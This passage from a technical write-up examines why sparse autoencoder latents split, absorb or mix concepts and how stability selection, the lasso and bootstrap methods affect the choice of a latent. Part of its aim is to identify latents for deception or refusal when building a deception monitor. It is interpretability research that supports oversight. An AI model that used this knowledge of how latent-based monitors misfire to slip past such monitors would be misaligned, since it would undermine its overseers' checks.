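Researchers first saw splitting, in which several latents divide up one concept, when they compared small and large dictionaries. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recount an early case in which one latent for base64 text (data encoded as ordinary characters) became three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Splitting also occurs within a single dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with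 a capital "L". Adding the second latent to a classifier for the letter raised its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number between 0 and 1, by about 0.08. They consider this kind of splitting fairly harmless because both latents are easy to find, though someone who keeps only the top latent still loses part of the concept.

Larger dictionaries can also fuse concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active at a time, so training for sparsity favours it. "Blue" then has no latent of its own and is split across "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle". If the shapes are equally common, the best single latent misses two thirds of the blue examples.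 A good reconstruction score does not rule this out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that an SAE can do well on standard evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several latents.

### Why the sparsity objective rewards absorption

In absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs that contain its concept, because a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple setting.

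Let $f_1$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "sun" is $f_1$, and the activation for "short" is $f_1 + f_2$. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. For "short", both latents have the value 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2.

Now suppose we change the second latent's decoder direction to $f_1 + f_2$ and the first latent's encoder direction to $f_1 - f_2$. Nothing changes on "sun". On "short", the first latent's value is $(f_1 - f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - 1 = 0$, and the second latent reconstructs the whole activation alone. Reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty is now only 1.

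Intermediate degrees of absorption work too. With decoder directions $f_1$ and $f_2 + \delta f_1$, and encoder directions $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and $f_2$, the two latents take the values $1-\delta$ and $1$ on "short", and reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1. If $p_{10}$ is the probability of the general feature alone and $p_{11}$ the probability of both features, the average penalty is

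$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2-\delta)$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. Suppose the general feature is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The penalty is then 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. Many SAEs fix every decoder direction at length 1, which forces the second latent's activation up to about 1.41, but the penalty still falls, to about 0.27.

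Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned the absorbing solution. When the two features occurred independently, it learned one clean latent for each. Absorption also appeared in TopK SAEs. These have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but they limit how many latents can be active at once, and absorption frees one of those places for another latent.

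The proof assumes that every feature has the same strength whenever it is present. When Chanin and colleagues let the general feature's strength vary, absorption was only partial. The general latent had a value of 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs with both features at full strength, and fell to 0 when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75.

*HiPACE* (2026) analyses a related case, in which a dictionary keeps the shared direction of a family, such as fruit, and loses the separate directions for apple, banana and pear. (It calls this absorption as well, though here the specific cases disappear into the general one.) With $k$ children active and $\alpha$ the size of what distinguishes each child from its parent, the shared direction becomes cheaper once the sparsity penalty exceeds

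$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Ignoring the children's differences adds $k\alpha^2$ to the squared error and reduces the number of active latents by $k-1$. For two children with $\alpha = 0.5$, this gives the same threshold of 0.5.

These calculations show which solutions the objective rewards, but training may not reach them. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 SAEs trained on artificial data with nested features. The SAEs reconstructed the data nearly perfectly, but none recovered all the features or merged them as the theory predicts. Most of the true features had no good match among the latents.

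### The first-letter study

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a concept with indisputable labels, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the activation at the word to be spelled. For each letter, they trained a dense probe on 80% of the words, tested it on the rest, and picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They used Google's public dictionaries, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and some they trained themselves on two other small models.

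In one dictionary, latent 6510 looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation was about five times as large as latent 6510's usually is. So it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 usually does.

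The team then set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the other letters' scores. For "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the component along the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the information about the letter was passing through a latent that any researcher would label "short".

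Chanin and colleagues use a strict measure of absorption. It counts a word only if the probe gets the letter right, none of the main latents for that letter activates, and a single other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, has a much larger effect than any of the rest. The measure misses partial absorption and cases in which several latents absorb the letter together. It also stops working at around layer 18, where the model has already moved the letter information to a later token. Even so, they found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

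The same study contains some of the better evidence for picking a single latent. Chanin and colleagues repeated the selection by fitting a logistic regression with a lasso penalty on the latents and keeping the latent with the largest positive weight. The average F1 scores across layers and sparsity levels were nearly identical to those from the original selection. For most letters, one latent, or at most a couple, was much more similar to the probe than the others, and they think any reasonable method would find the same one.

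This suggests that easy concepts can have one latent that is clearly the best match. But the comparison uses average scores, and both rules rely on logistic regressions fitted to the same set of precise labels. Deception has no labels of that quality, so the two rules may not agree on it. Even a latent that is clearly the best match can miss some cases of its concept, as latent 6510 does.

### Too few latents, or too few active at once

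Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that small dictionaries have the opposite problem, which they call hedging. If two features are correlated and the SAE has a latent for only one of them, that latent picks up part of the other.

Suppose an SAE has only one latent for the two features in the absorption example, which occur at the same frequencies as before. If the latent's direction is exactly $f_1$, it leaves out $f_2$, and the average squared error is 0.05. Tilting the direction towards $f_2$ makes the reconstruction slightly worse on the 20% of inputs that contain $f_1$ alone and better on the 5% that contain both. The best direction contains about 0.24 of $f_2$ for each unit of $f_1$ and lowers the error to about 0.038. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on such data learned a ratio of about a quarter.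 Raising the sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as before. When the features tend to exclude each other, the latent's direction contains a negative amount of $f_2$.

Hedging can be measured in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and comparing how far the old decoder directions move along the new ones with how far they move along random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the extra movement along the new directions was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but it didn't reach zero even at 65,536. A feature without its own latent can therefore leave traces in many others. A search for that concept will return several weak candidates, none of which is dedicated to it.

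Allowing too few latents to be active at once can cause the same mixing, even if the dictionary has the right size. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data from five features, with two active on average and the first correlated with the other four. An SAE allowed two active latents on average recovered all five features. They then started an SAE at this correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features all took on a component of the first.

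In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE restricted to 5 active latents had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same restriction. Choosing the one with lower error would mean rejecting the correct dictionary. Allowing too few active latents spoiled every latent, while allowing too many also caused mixing but left many latents correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents. They base this on a measure of how similar the decoder directions are. In their artificial data, the measure was lowest at the correct setting, and in Gemma-2-2B it pointed to the setting where sparse probes worked best.

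### Concepts with several dimensions

Some concepts would need several latents even if training worked perfectly. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which lies in a plane, and a single direction can't span a plane. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) also points to evidence that refusal has several axes, including hypothetical narrative and role-play.

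One argument is that each type of SAE can find only concepts with a certain shape. A latent in the basic ReLU design is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations for each input. Whether a latent is active therefore depends on the other latents, which allows more complicated boundaries, but the number of active latents stays the same however many dimensions the input's concepts need. Because of these differences, two types of SAE may represent the same concept differently.

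*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition under which one latent in the ReLU design can separate a concept from everything else. The smallest region without dents or holes that contains all examples of the concept must not overlap the corresponding region for everything else. On a circle of weekdays, one boundary can separate Monday from the other days, but no single boundary can separate the whole circle from unrelated texts in its middle unless those texts differ from the weekdays in some further dimension. Several latents can cover the circle together, each active on one arc and each a partial match for "day of the week". Meeting the condition means only that a suitable latent could exist, so a particular dictionary may still lack one.

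### Two regressions that are easy to confuse

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, write that the irrepresentable condition is "necessarily violated" in the overcomplete dictionaries used for language models, meaning those with more latents than the activation has entries. Their statement is about a different regression from the one that selects latents for a concept, so it doesn't imply that the lasso can't select the right ones.

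| | Rebuilding an activation | Predicting a label |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | One activation vector, $x$ | Labels of many texts, $y$ |
| Rows | Entries of the activation | Texts |
| Columns | Decoder directions | Latents' activations |
| Coefficients | How active each latent is on this token | How much each latent counts towards the concept |
| Overlap that matters | Cosine similarity of decoder directions | Correlation of activations across texts |

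Chaudhry and colleagues discuss the first regression, and even there "necessarily" is too strong if it means for every input. The condition depends on which latents are active. It almost always holds when only one is, but when ten are active and at right angles to each other, an inactive latent breaks it if its cosine similarities with them average just 0.1. Packing many directions into a small space makes such overlaps more likely, but sparse codes can still be recoverable. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) cite the standard result that, for suitably random directions, about 920 dimensions are enough for a nonlinear method to handle a million possible concepts with 100 active at once. The activations of many language models have about 4,000 dimensions.

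The absorption example shows that we can't infer anything directly about the second regression from a violation in the first, because absorption increased the overlap in one and removed most of it in the other. In the dictionary without absorption, the two decoder directions are at right angles, but the two latents are often active together, and their activations have a correlation of 0.40. With full absorption, the cosine similarity of the directions rises to 0.71, but the latents are never active together, and the correlation of their activations falls to −0.11.

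*MetaSAEs* (2026) describes an SAE for GPT-2 large trained with an extra penalty on latents whose decoder directions can be broken down into those of other latents. Its latents were active together less often than those of an ordinary SAE with the same average number of active latents, but its reconstruction error was 9.3% higher.

Correlations between activations also depend on which texts are used, whereas decoder directions are fixed once training ends. In the scam example from the previous section, the general latent had a correlation of 0.71 with the romance-scam latent. If a researcher collects only romance scams and ordinary messages, the two latents have identical activations, and no selection rule can distinguish them. If there are fewer texts than latents, some columns of the table must also be exact linear combinations of others, regardless of the dictionary.

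To find out whether a regression can pick out the right latents, a researcher has to measure correlations between the candidates' activations on the labelled texts. For yes-or-no labels, the ambiguous texts should count most. The true support, meaning the set of right latents, is unknown, so the researcher can test the irrepresentable condition only for supports that seem plausible, for example by checking whether the lasso would choose latents A and B if they were the right ones. The similarity of decoder directions is also worth reporting, but it is relevant to reconstruction and to the effect of adding those directions to the model's activations, rather than to the regression's choice of latents.

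### The encoder approximates the exact code

For a fixed dictionary, the exact sparse code of an activation is the solution to the first regression. Finding it takes an iterative algorithm that adjusts all the latents together until they fit the activation. An SAE's encoder instead computes every latent's value in a single step.

Suppose two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71 and the activation lies exactly along the second. The exact code contains only the second latent, because that latent alone reconstructs the activation. If the encoder only compares the activation with each decoder direction, it gives the second latent a value of 1 and the first a value of 0.71. To bring the first latent's value to zero, training has to lower its offset or turn its encoder direction away from the second latent's direction. Either change also affects the first latent on inputs where it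 should be active.

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the problem grows as directions overlap more, because slight changes in the activation then cause abrupt changes in the exact code, which a one-step encoder can't reproduce. On artificial data whose directions had almost no shared component, all the SAE designs they tried worked reasonably well. When they made the directions highly similar, over 95% of the latents in TopK SAEs were never active at typical sparsity levels. Their own design, which adds the elastic net's squared penalty and the adaptive lasso's weights to SAE training, reduced this to about 41%.

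A better encoder would not be enough, though. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with an exact solver and compared the two on new combinations of known concepts. The solver recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it had the true dictionary, but it still fell short with the SAE's dictionary because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. If a concept has no good direction in the dictionary, recomputing the activations won't create one. Researchers also search the activations that the encoder produces, so guarantees about the exact solver's output don't automatically apply to them.

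### Are there atomic features to find?

All these mechanisms might be faults of current SAEs, and the model might still have one definite set of basic features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest recent case that it does. They assume that every representation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed dictionary, that these directions don't overlap too much, and that every combination of $K$ directions occurs, with freely varying strengths. They prove that no other dictionary can describe the representations exactly with fewer than $K$ active directions, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ for some inputs. The theorem doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that also use $K$.

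A second theorem says that an SAE too small to hold every atomic feature should still recover the most common ones, if its sparsity level is right. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the decoder directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. They also predicted that a general latent lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. The recall of the latent for words starting with "a", the share of such words on which it was active, did this for several two-letter beginnings:

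| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The largest SAEs also had more active latents per text. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same number of active latents, the dip disappeared. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that too few active latents cause mixing.

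Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs find such units. They inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, using eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma 2 2B. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had lacked that information. Others mostly repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained, and some of those resembled several of its latents. Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that larger dictionaries are unlikely to converge on one correct set, though they are unsure whether such a set exists.

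The Einstein result is weaker evidence against atomic features than it looks. Because Einstein is always a scientist, absorption would add the "scientist" direction to an Einstein latent even if the model had separate atomic features for "Einstein" and "scientist". Peng and colleagues interpret latents like this as "molecules" that should split into simpler latents in larger dictionaries with enough active latents. They also respond to the argument from circles and other curved shapes by showing that small sets of ordinary latents can reproduce the arrangement of dates and colours in their embedding models.

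Much of the disagreement is about whether the strengths of features vary independently. The "blue square" latent is efficient only if blueness and squareness always occur in the same proportion. Full absorption works only if the specific feature is never stronger than the general one. Otherwise the general latent would need a negative value, which the SAE doesn't allow. Peng and colleagues assume that strengths vary independently, while the examples that favour fused latents keep them fixed. Their results for embedding models suggest that the assumption is good enough to be useful there. They have not yet tested it on the token-by-token activations inside language models, where researchers look for latents for deception or refusal.

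If they are right, larger dictionaries with a suitable sparsity level will have cleaner latents, but choosing a latent for a concept could still be difficult. A dictionary that recovers both general and specific features would contain the general scam latent and the latents for romance scams and fake invoices, the same combination from which the lasso selected the wrong pair.

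## Would the same latent be chosen from different examples?

Even a dictionary that recovered every feature of a model would contain overlapping latents, and a selection rule would have to choose between them. For a fixed dictionary, the choice depends on the labelled texts. With the simplest rule, we can calculate how often another sample of texts would lead to a different latent.

### Two close latents

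Take two latents whose activations have variance 1 within each class and a correlation of $r$ with each other. A researcher has $m$ texts with the concept and $m$ without, and keeps the latent with the larger difference in mean activation. Each class mean has a sampling variance of $1/m$, so each latent's score has a variance of $2/m$. Both scores come from the same texts, so their errors partly cancel in the gap between them, which has a standard deviation of

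$$\sqrt{\frac{4(1-r)}{m}}$$

With 100 texts per class and a correlation of 0.9, this is about 0.063. The better latent then scores higher in about 79% of samples if its true lead is 0.05, and in about 56% if its lead is 0.01. Two teams with separate samples would choose the same latent 66% of the time with the larger lead and 51% of the time with the smaller one. Choosing the better latent 95% of the time would take about 430 texts per class for the larger lead and about 10,800 for the smaller one.

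For a given lead, a higher correlation between two latents makes the better one easier to identify, because more of the error cancels. But the lead is usually small when the latents are highly correlated. Suppose the better latent has a mean difference of 1 and the other is a noisy copy, related to the concept only through the first. The lead is then $1-r$. With 100 texts per class, the better latent is chosen about 94% of the time at a correlation of 0.9, 69% at 0.99 and 56% at 0.999.

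These figures assume that the errors in the means are roughly normal. This assumption is poor for a latent that is active on only five or ten of the texts, because one extra example can change its score a lot.

### Counting wins across half-samples

A researcher normally has only one sample, and can imitate the others by drawing repeatedly from it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann turned this idea into stability selection, which works with any selection rule:

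1. Draw a random half of the labelled texts, without replacement.
2. Run the selection rule on that half and keep $q$ latents. For mean difference these are the $q$ with the highest scores, and for the lasso they are the first $q$ to enter as the penalty falls.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. For each latent, calculate the selection frequency, the share of half-samples in which the rule kept it.
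5. Keep the latents whose frequency is at least a threshold $t$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried this on measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They left six genes intact and shuffled the rest across the samples, which destroyed any relation to vitamin production but preserved the correlations among the shuffled genes. The ordinary lasso, with its penalty set by cross-validation, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by selection frequency, four of the six intact genes ranked above every shuffled gene.

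They also proved a limit on errors. Let $V$ be the number of irrelevant latents that pass the threshold and $p$ the number of latents in the dictionary. Under certain assumptions, its expected value satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2t-1)\,p}$$

With 16,384 latents, 50 kept per half-sample and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is about 0.19 false selections. At a threshold of 0.6, it rises to about 0.76.

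Each split divides the texts into two halves. Under the assumptions, the rule keeps a given irrelevant latent in one half with probability at most $q/p$, or 0.3% here. The halves share no texts, so the probability of keeping it in both is at most $(q/p)^2$. A latent that reaches a frequency of $t$ is missing from at most a share $1-t$ of the halves, so it appears in both halves of at least a share $2t-1$ of the splits. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, the probability that an irrelevant latent does so is at most $(q/p)^2/(2t-1)$. Summing over at most $p$ irrelevant latents gives the bound.

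The bound is much weaker when $q$ is large. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a software package for scientific data, describes its method as stability selection. In each round it selects every variable of above-median importance, which is half of all variables, and it requires a selection frequency of 70%. With those settings, the formula would allow 10,240 false selections in a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

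### What a high frequency means

A selection frequency of 90% does not mean that the latent has a 90% chance of being the best one. In the two-latent example, the gap measured in half-samples of one dataset varies around the gap observed in that dataset, not around the true gap. It varies about as much as the gap observed in whole datasets varies around the true gap. If the two latents are equally good, the frequency with which the first one wins is therefore equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%. In about one dataset in five, one of the two will win at least 90% of the half-samples by luck. Bootstrap samples, which contain as many texts as the original dataset but are drawn with replacement, behave the same way.

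Selection frequencies across resamples are also biased estimates of how often a latent would win in new full-size datasets. In the example, a latent with a true lead of 0.05 wins 79% of full-size samples but, on average, only about 71% of half-samples or bootstrap samples. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) reports a similar bias in lasso simulations, where bootstrap selection frequencies differed from those in new datasets. The bias was largely the same with half-samples.

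If the winning latent ranks first in only, say, 40% of half-samples, the labelled texts can't establish that it is better than its rivals. It may still be closely related to the concept, because several good latents can each rank first in some of the half-samples.

### Why a proxy can pass

The error bound needs three assumptions. The texts must be independent draws from one source. The selection rule must be no worse than random guessing, which is rarely a problem. The third assumption, the hardest to meet, is that the irrelevant latents are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their probabilities of selection. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (Hofner, Boccuto and Göker, 2014) explains that in practice every irrelevant variable should have the same correlation with the relevant ones.

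SAE latents don't meet that requirement. For a concept such as deception, a latent for fiction or for arguments is likely to correlate much more strongly with the label than a latent for French verbs. The bound effectively assumes that all of these latents have the same 0.3% chance of being selected. If the fiction latent is selected in 95% of half-samples because deceptive texts are more often fictional, the assumption is false and the limit of 0.19 no longer applies.

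The weakness is most obvious for a rule that keeps a single winner. With $q=1$ and a threshold of 0.9, the formula allows only 0.00008 false selections in a dictionary of 16,384 latents. The bound is this low only because it assumes that irrelevant latents resemble one another and would therefore split the wins thousands of ways, an assumption that fails if one strong proxy wins every time.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated a case of this with two relevant variables and an irrelevant one that was equally correlated with both. When the correlation was above the limit of 0.5 described earlier, the ordinary lasso always included the irrelevant variable. Its selection frequency would therefore be close to 100%, and no threshold could remove it.

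Hofner and colleagues argue that an irrelevant variable with an above-average chance of selection is hard to think of as noise. That is reasonable for a biologist who wants a list of genes to study further. It's less helpful to someone building a deception monitor, who wants to avoid choosing a latent that is strongly related to deception in the labelled texts but responds to something else.

In tests with real gene data, the number of false selections stayed close to the intended limit even though exchangeability probably failed. But Meinshausen and Bühlmann had picked the relevant genes at random and generated the outcomes themselves, so the labelling of outcomes was not confounded.

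### Complementary pairs

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the assumptions about exchangeability and random guessing. Their version draws half-samples in pairs, running the rule on both halves of the texts each time. They recommend 50 pairs, or 100 runs, but their basic bound holds even with one pair.

The change in what the bound covers is more important than the change in sampling. Shah and Samworth don't try to separate relevant variables from irrelevant ones. They define each variable's selection probability as the chance that the rule would select it from a new dataset half the size of the original. They then limit the expected number of variables that pass the threshold despite having a selection probability of at most $\theta$:

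$$\mathbb{E}\big(\text{low-probability variables kept}\big) \le \frac{\theta}{2t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big(\text{low-probability variables the rule keeps on one half-sample}\big)$$

If $\theta$ is the average selection probability, $q/p$, the right-hand side is at most $q^2/((2t-1)p)$, the same number as before. For the earlier dictionary, the expected number of latents that pass despite below-average selection probabilities is at most 0.19. The bound defines errors by how often the rule selects a latent, so it doesn't count a proxy as an error if the rule consistently selects it.

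The bound is tighter if, for each low-probability variable, the share of pairs in which the rule selects it from both halves has a distribution with a single peak. Shah and Samworth found that this usually held in simulations. With 50 pairs, this assumption lowers the limit for the same dictionary from 0.19 to about 0.07, so a researcher can use a lower threshold for the same protection and miss fewer relevant latents. High correlations reduce this advantage. When neighbouring variables in the simulations had correlations of 0.75 or more, the method detected fewer of the relevant ones, because selection probabilities were spread out instead of mostly being close to zero.

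Shah and Samworth applied the method to measurements of 1,908 genes in 62 samples of colon tissue, 40 of them from tumours. They drew each subsample with the same proportion of tumours as the full dataset, because otherwise some subsamples could have contained only one kind of tissue. The method kept five genes, which separated the two kinds quite well. Stratifying this way also makes sense for concept labels, especially when few of the texts contain the concept.

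With strict settings, stability selection can select nothing. In one set of tests on the colon data, the original bound led to an average of 0.0 selected genes. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (Werner, 2022) found that the method could return an empty set on noisy data with many variables, and proposed choosing the threshold by how well the resulting model predicts new data. That is useful for prediction, but for naming a latent, an empty set may be the more accurate result.

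### Randomising the penalties

Resampling texts can't correct the lasso when it prefers the wrong variable in every sample. The randomised lasso also changes the penalties from run to run. Each latent gets a random weight $W_j$ between $\alpha$ and 1, and the lasso then minimises the usual prediction error plus

$$\lambda\sum_j \frac{|\beta_j|}{W_j}$$

A latent with a weight of 0.5 has twice the usual penalty in that run. These penalties are set at random, unlike the adaptive lasso's. One run is of little use, but many runs can show which latents are still selected despite the random penalties.

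To see how this helps, suppose that an irrelevant latent has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two relevant latents, which are uncorrelated with each other and have positive coefficients. The sum in the irrepresentable condition is 1.2, so the ordinary lasso includes the irrelevant latent. With random weights, the condition becomes

$$W_3\left(\frac{0.6}{W_1}+\frac{0.6}{W_2}\right) < 1$$

where $W_3$ belongs to the irrelevant latent. If each weight is 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, the condition holds in three of the eight possible combinations. When there is plenty of data and a small penalty, the relevant latents survive in all eight, and the irrelevant one survives in five. Its frequency falls to about 63%, and a threshold of 0.9 removes it.

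In the vitamin data, the randomised lasso ranked all six intact genes above every shuffled one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the method can work where the irrepresentable condition fails, provided the relevant coefficients are large enough and the threshold is high enough. Their proof also requires that no small group of variables is close to linearly dependent, so it doesn't cover the general scam latent G, which is an exact sum of A (romance scams) and B (fake invoices).

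Random penalties don't reliably recover the right pair in that case. For the severity score A + 0.8B, with no noise and a very small $\lambda$, the selection frequencies over the eight combinations of weights are:

| Lower of the two weights | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary lasso) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 13% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 50% | 63% |

Stronger randomisation makes B a candidate again, but G still has a higher frequency. With a threshold of 0.9 and a lower weight of 0.5, the researcher would keep only A and miss fake invoices altogether.

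Another way to randomise the choice is to consider only a random subset of the candidates in each run. Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014), in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, analysed a model that is close to the usual search for a latent. Each variable has a true score, and the selection rule picks the variable with the highest noisy version of that score. Under certain assumptions, there is a best size for the subset. In their experiments, random subsets generally improved the selection unless they were too small.

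Small subsets can make selection more stable but less informative. *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) proves a stronger stability guarantee for forward selection, a method that adds one variable at a time, as the subsets get smaller. In the extreme case, where variables are chosen entirely at random, they all have the same expected selection frequency. The frequencies are then very stable but contain no information about which variables matter.

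### What the bootstrap can and can't do

*Bolasso* (Bach, 2008) runs the lasso on many bootstrap samples, keeps only the variables that every run selects, and refits those variables without a penalty. It resembles stability selection with a threshold of 100%.

Bach proved that, with a suitable penalty, this method finds the right variables as the sample grows, even when the irrepresentable condition fails. The penalty has to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, which keeps it about as large as the sampling noise. The lasso then almost always selects the relevant variables but by chance leaves each irrelevant one out of some runs, so intersecting the selected sets removes the irrelevant ones. With a larger penalty, an irrelevant variable that violates the condition can be selected in every run, as in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulation.

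The theorem assumes a fixed number of variables, none of which is an exact combination of the others. Dictionaries are far from meeting these conditions. The finite-sample guarantee in *Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap* (Bach, 2009) requires the number of examples to exceed a multiple of the sixth power of the number of variables. For 16,384 latents, that power is about $2\times10^{25}$. Bach expected that further work could improve the rate, but in the paper's experiments, resampling whole examples also selected variables poorly when there were many variables relative to the sample size.

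Bach's remedy is to run the lasso once on all the data with a larger penalty, then use the bootstrap only on the variables that run selected. This procedure is proven for large sets of variables, under conditions weaker than the irrepresentable condition. But the first run must keep every relevant variable, because the later runs can't bring one back. In the scam example, the first run would drop B.

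Requiring every run to agree can also be too strict. On one of four real datasets in the 2008 paper, keeping only the variables selected in every run raised the prediction error from the ordinary lasso's 7.8 to 20.7. Keeping those selected in at least 90% of runs lowered it to 8.2.

A researcher might instead want to use the bootstrap to put a confidence interval around a latent's lasso coefficient, but the ordinary version doesn't work. *Distributional Consistency of Lasso by Perturbation Bootstrap* (2017) recounts a 2010 proof by Chatterjee and Lahiri that the residual bootstrap, which keeps the inputs fixed and resamples the prediction errors, fails when any true coefficient is zero. Nearly all the true coefficients should be zero in a sparse regression on a dictionary.

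The difficulty comes from the corner in the lasso penalty at zero. If an irrelevant latent gets an estimate of 0.02, the bootstrap uses 0.02 as the true value. The penalty always pulls this value down, whereas it pulls estimates of a coefficient that is really zero back from both sides. The simulated estimates therefore have a different distribution from the real ones, and the difference doesn't disappear as the sample grows.

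*Higher Order Refinements by Bootstrap in Lasso and other Penalized Regression Methods* (Das, Chatterjee and Lahiri, 2019) describes several repairs, including a modified residual bootstrap and one that gives the observations random weights. *Bootstrapping Lasso in Generalized Linear Models* (Choudhury and Das, 2024) develops two more versions for yes-or-no labels. But *Bootstrap Methods for Lasso-Type Estimators Under A Moving-Parameter Framework* (Cai and Lee) shows that bootstrap methods, even for the adaptive lasso, can't be equally reliable for all possible coefficients, particularly when some are close to zero. A narrow bootstrap interval around a weak latent's coefficient is therefore poor evidence that the latent matters.

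These results concern the distribution of coefficients, so they don't rule out stability selection or Bach's method, which count how often a latent is selected and don't need a valid interval for its coefficient.

### Measuring agreement between selected sets

Selection frequencies describe individual latents. When a study keeps several latents, it may also help to summarize how much the whole set changes with the Jaccard index. This is the number of latents that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two half-samples each give ten latents and eight are the same, the index is 8/12, or 0.67. If each half-sample gives only one latent, the index is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise.

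*A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) used the Jaccard index to compare sets of diagnosis codes selected from medical records to predict opioid use disorder. With 100 codes per set, the average index between sets chosen from different bootstrap samples was 0.69 for the elastic net (about 82 shared codes) and 0.98 for the most stable method (about 99). The paper suggests that correlated diagnoses caused the elastic net's lower score.

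The Jaccard index doesn't correct for agreement by chance. Two random sets of 50 would share 12.5 variables on average if there were 200 to choose from, but only 0.15 if there were 16,384. Nogueira and Brown (2016), in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, listed the properties that a good index should have and found that the ordinary correlation coefficient has them all. Write each selection as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each selected latent. If both sets contain $k$ latents and share $o$ of them, the correlation is

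$$\frac{o/k - k/p}{1-k/p}$$

This measure is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) developed a more general measure in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*. According to a University of Manchester summary, it provides confidence intervals and lets researchers test whether one selection method is more stable than another.

All these indices treat two near-identical latents as completely different. If half the samples yield one latent and half yield the other, the index is low even though the choice between them makes almost no practical difference. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses this case. A researcher who claims to have found one particular latent should still report the low index, because the claim is about that latent, not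 a group of similar ones.

### Resampling documents instead of tokens

Every method so far assumes independent examples, but tokens from the same document share a topic, an author and usually a label. Splitting the data by token puts parts of the same document in both halves, so the halves agree more than two new samples would.

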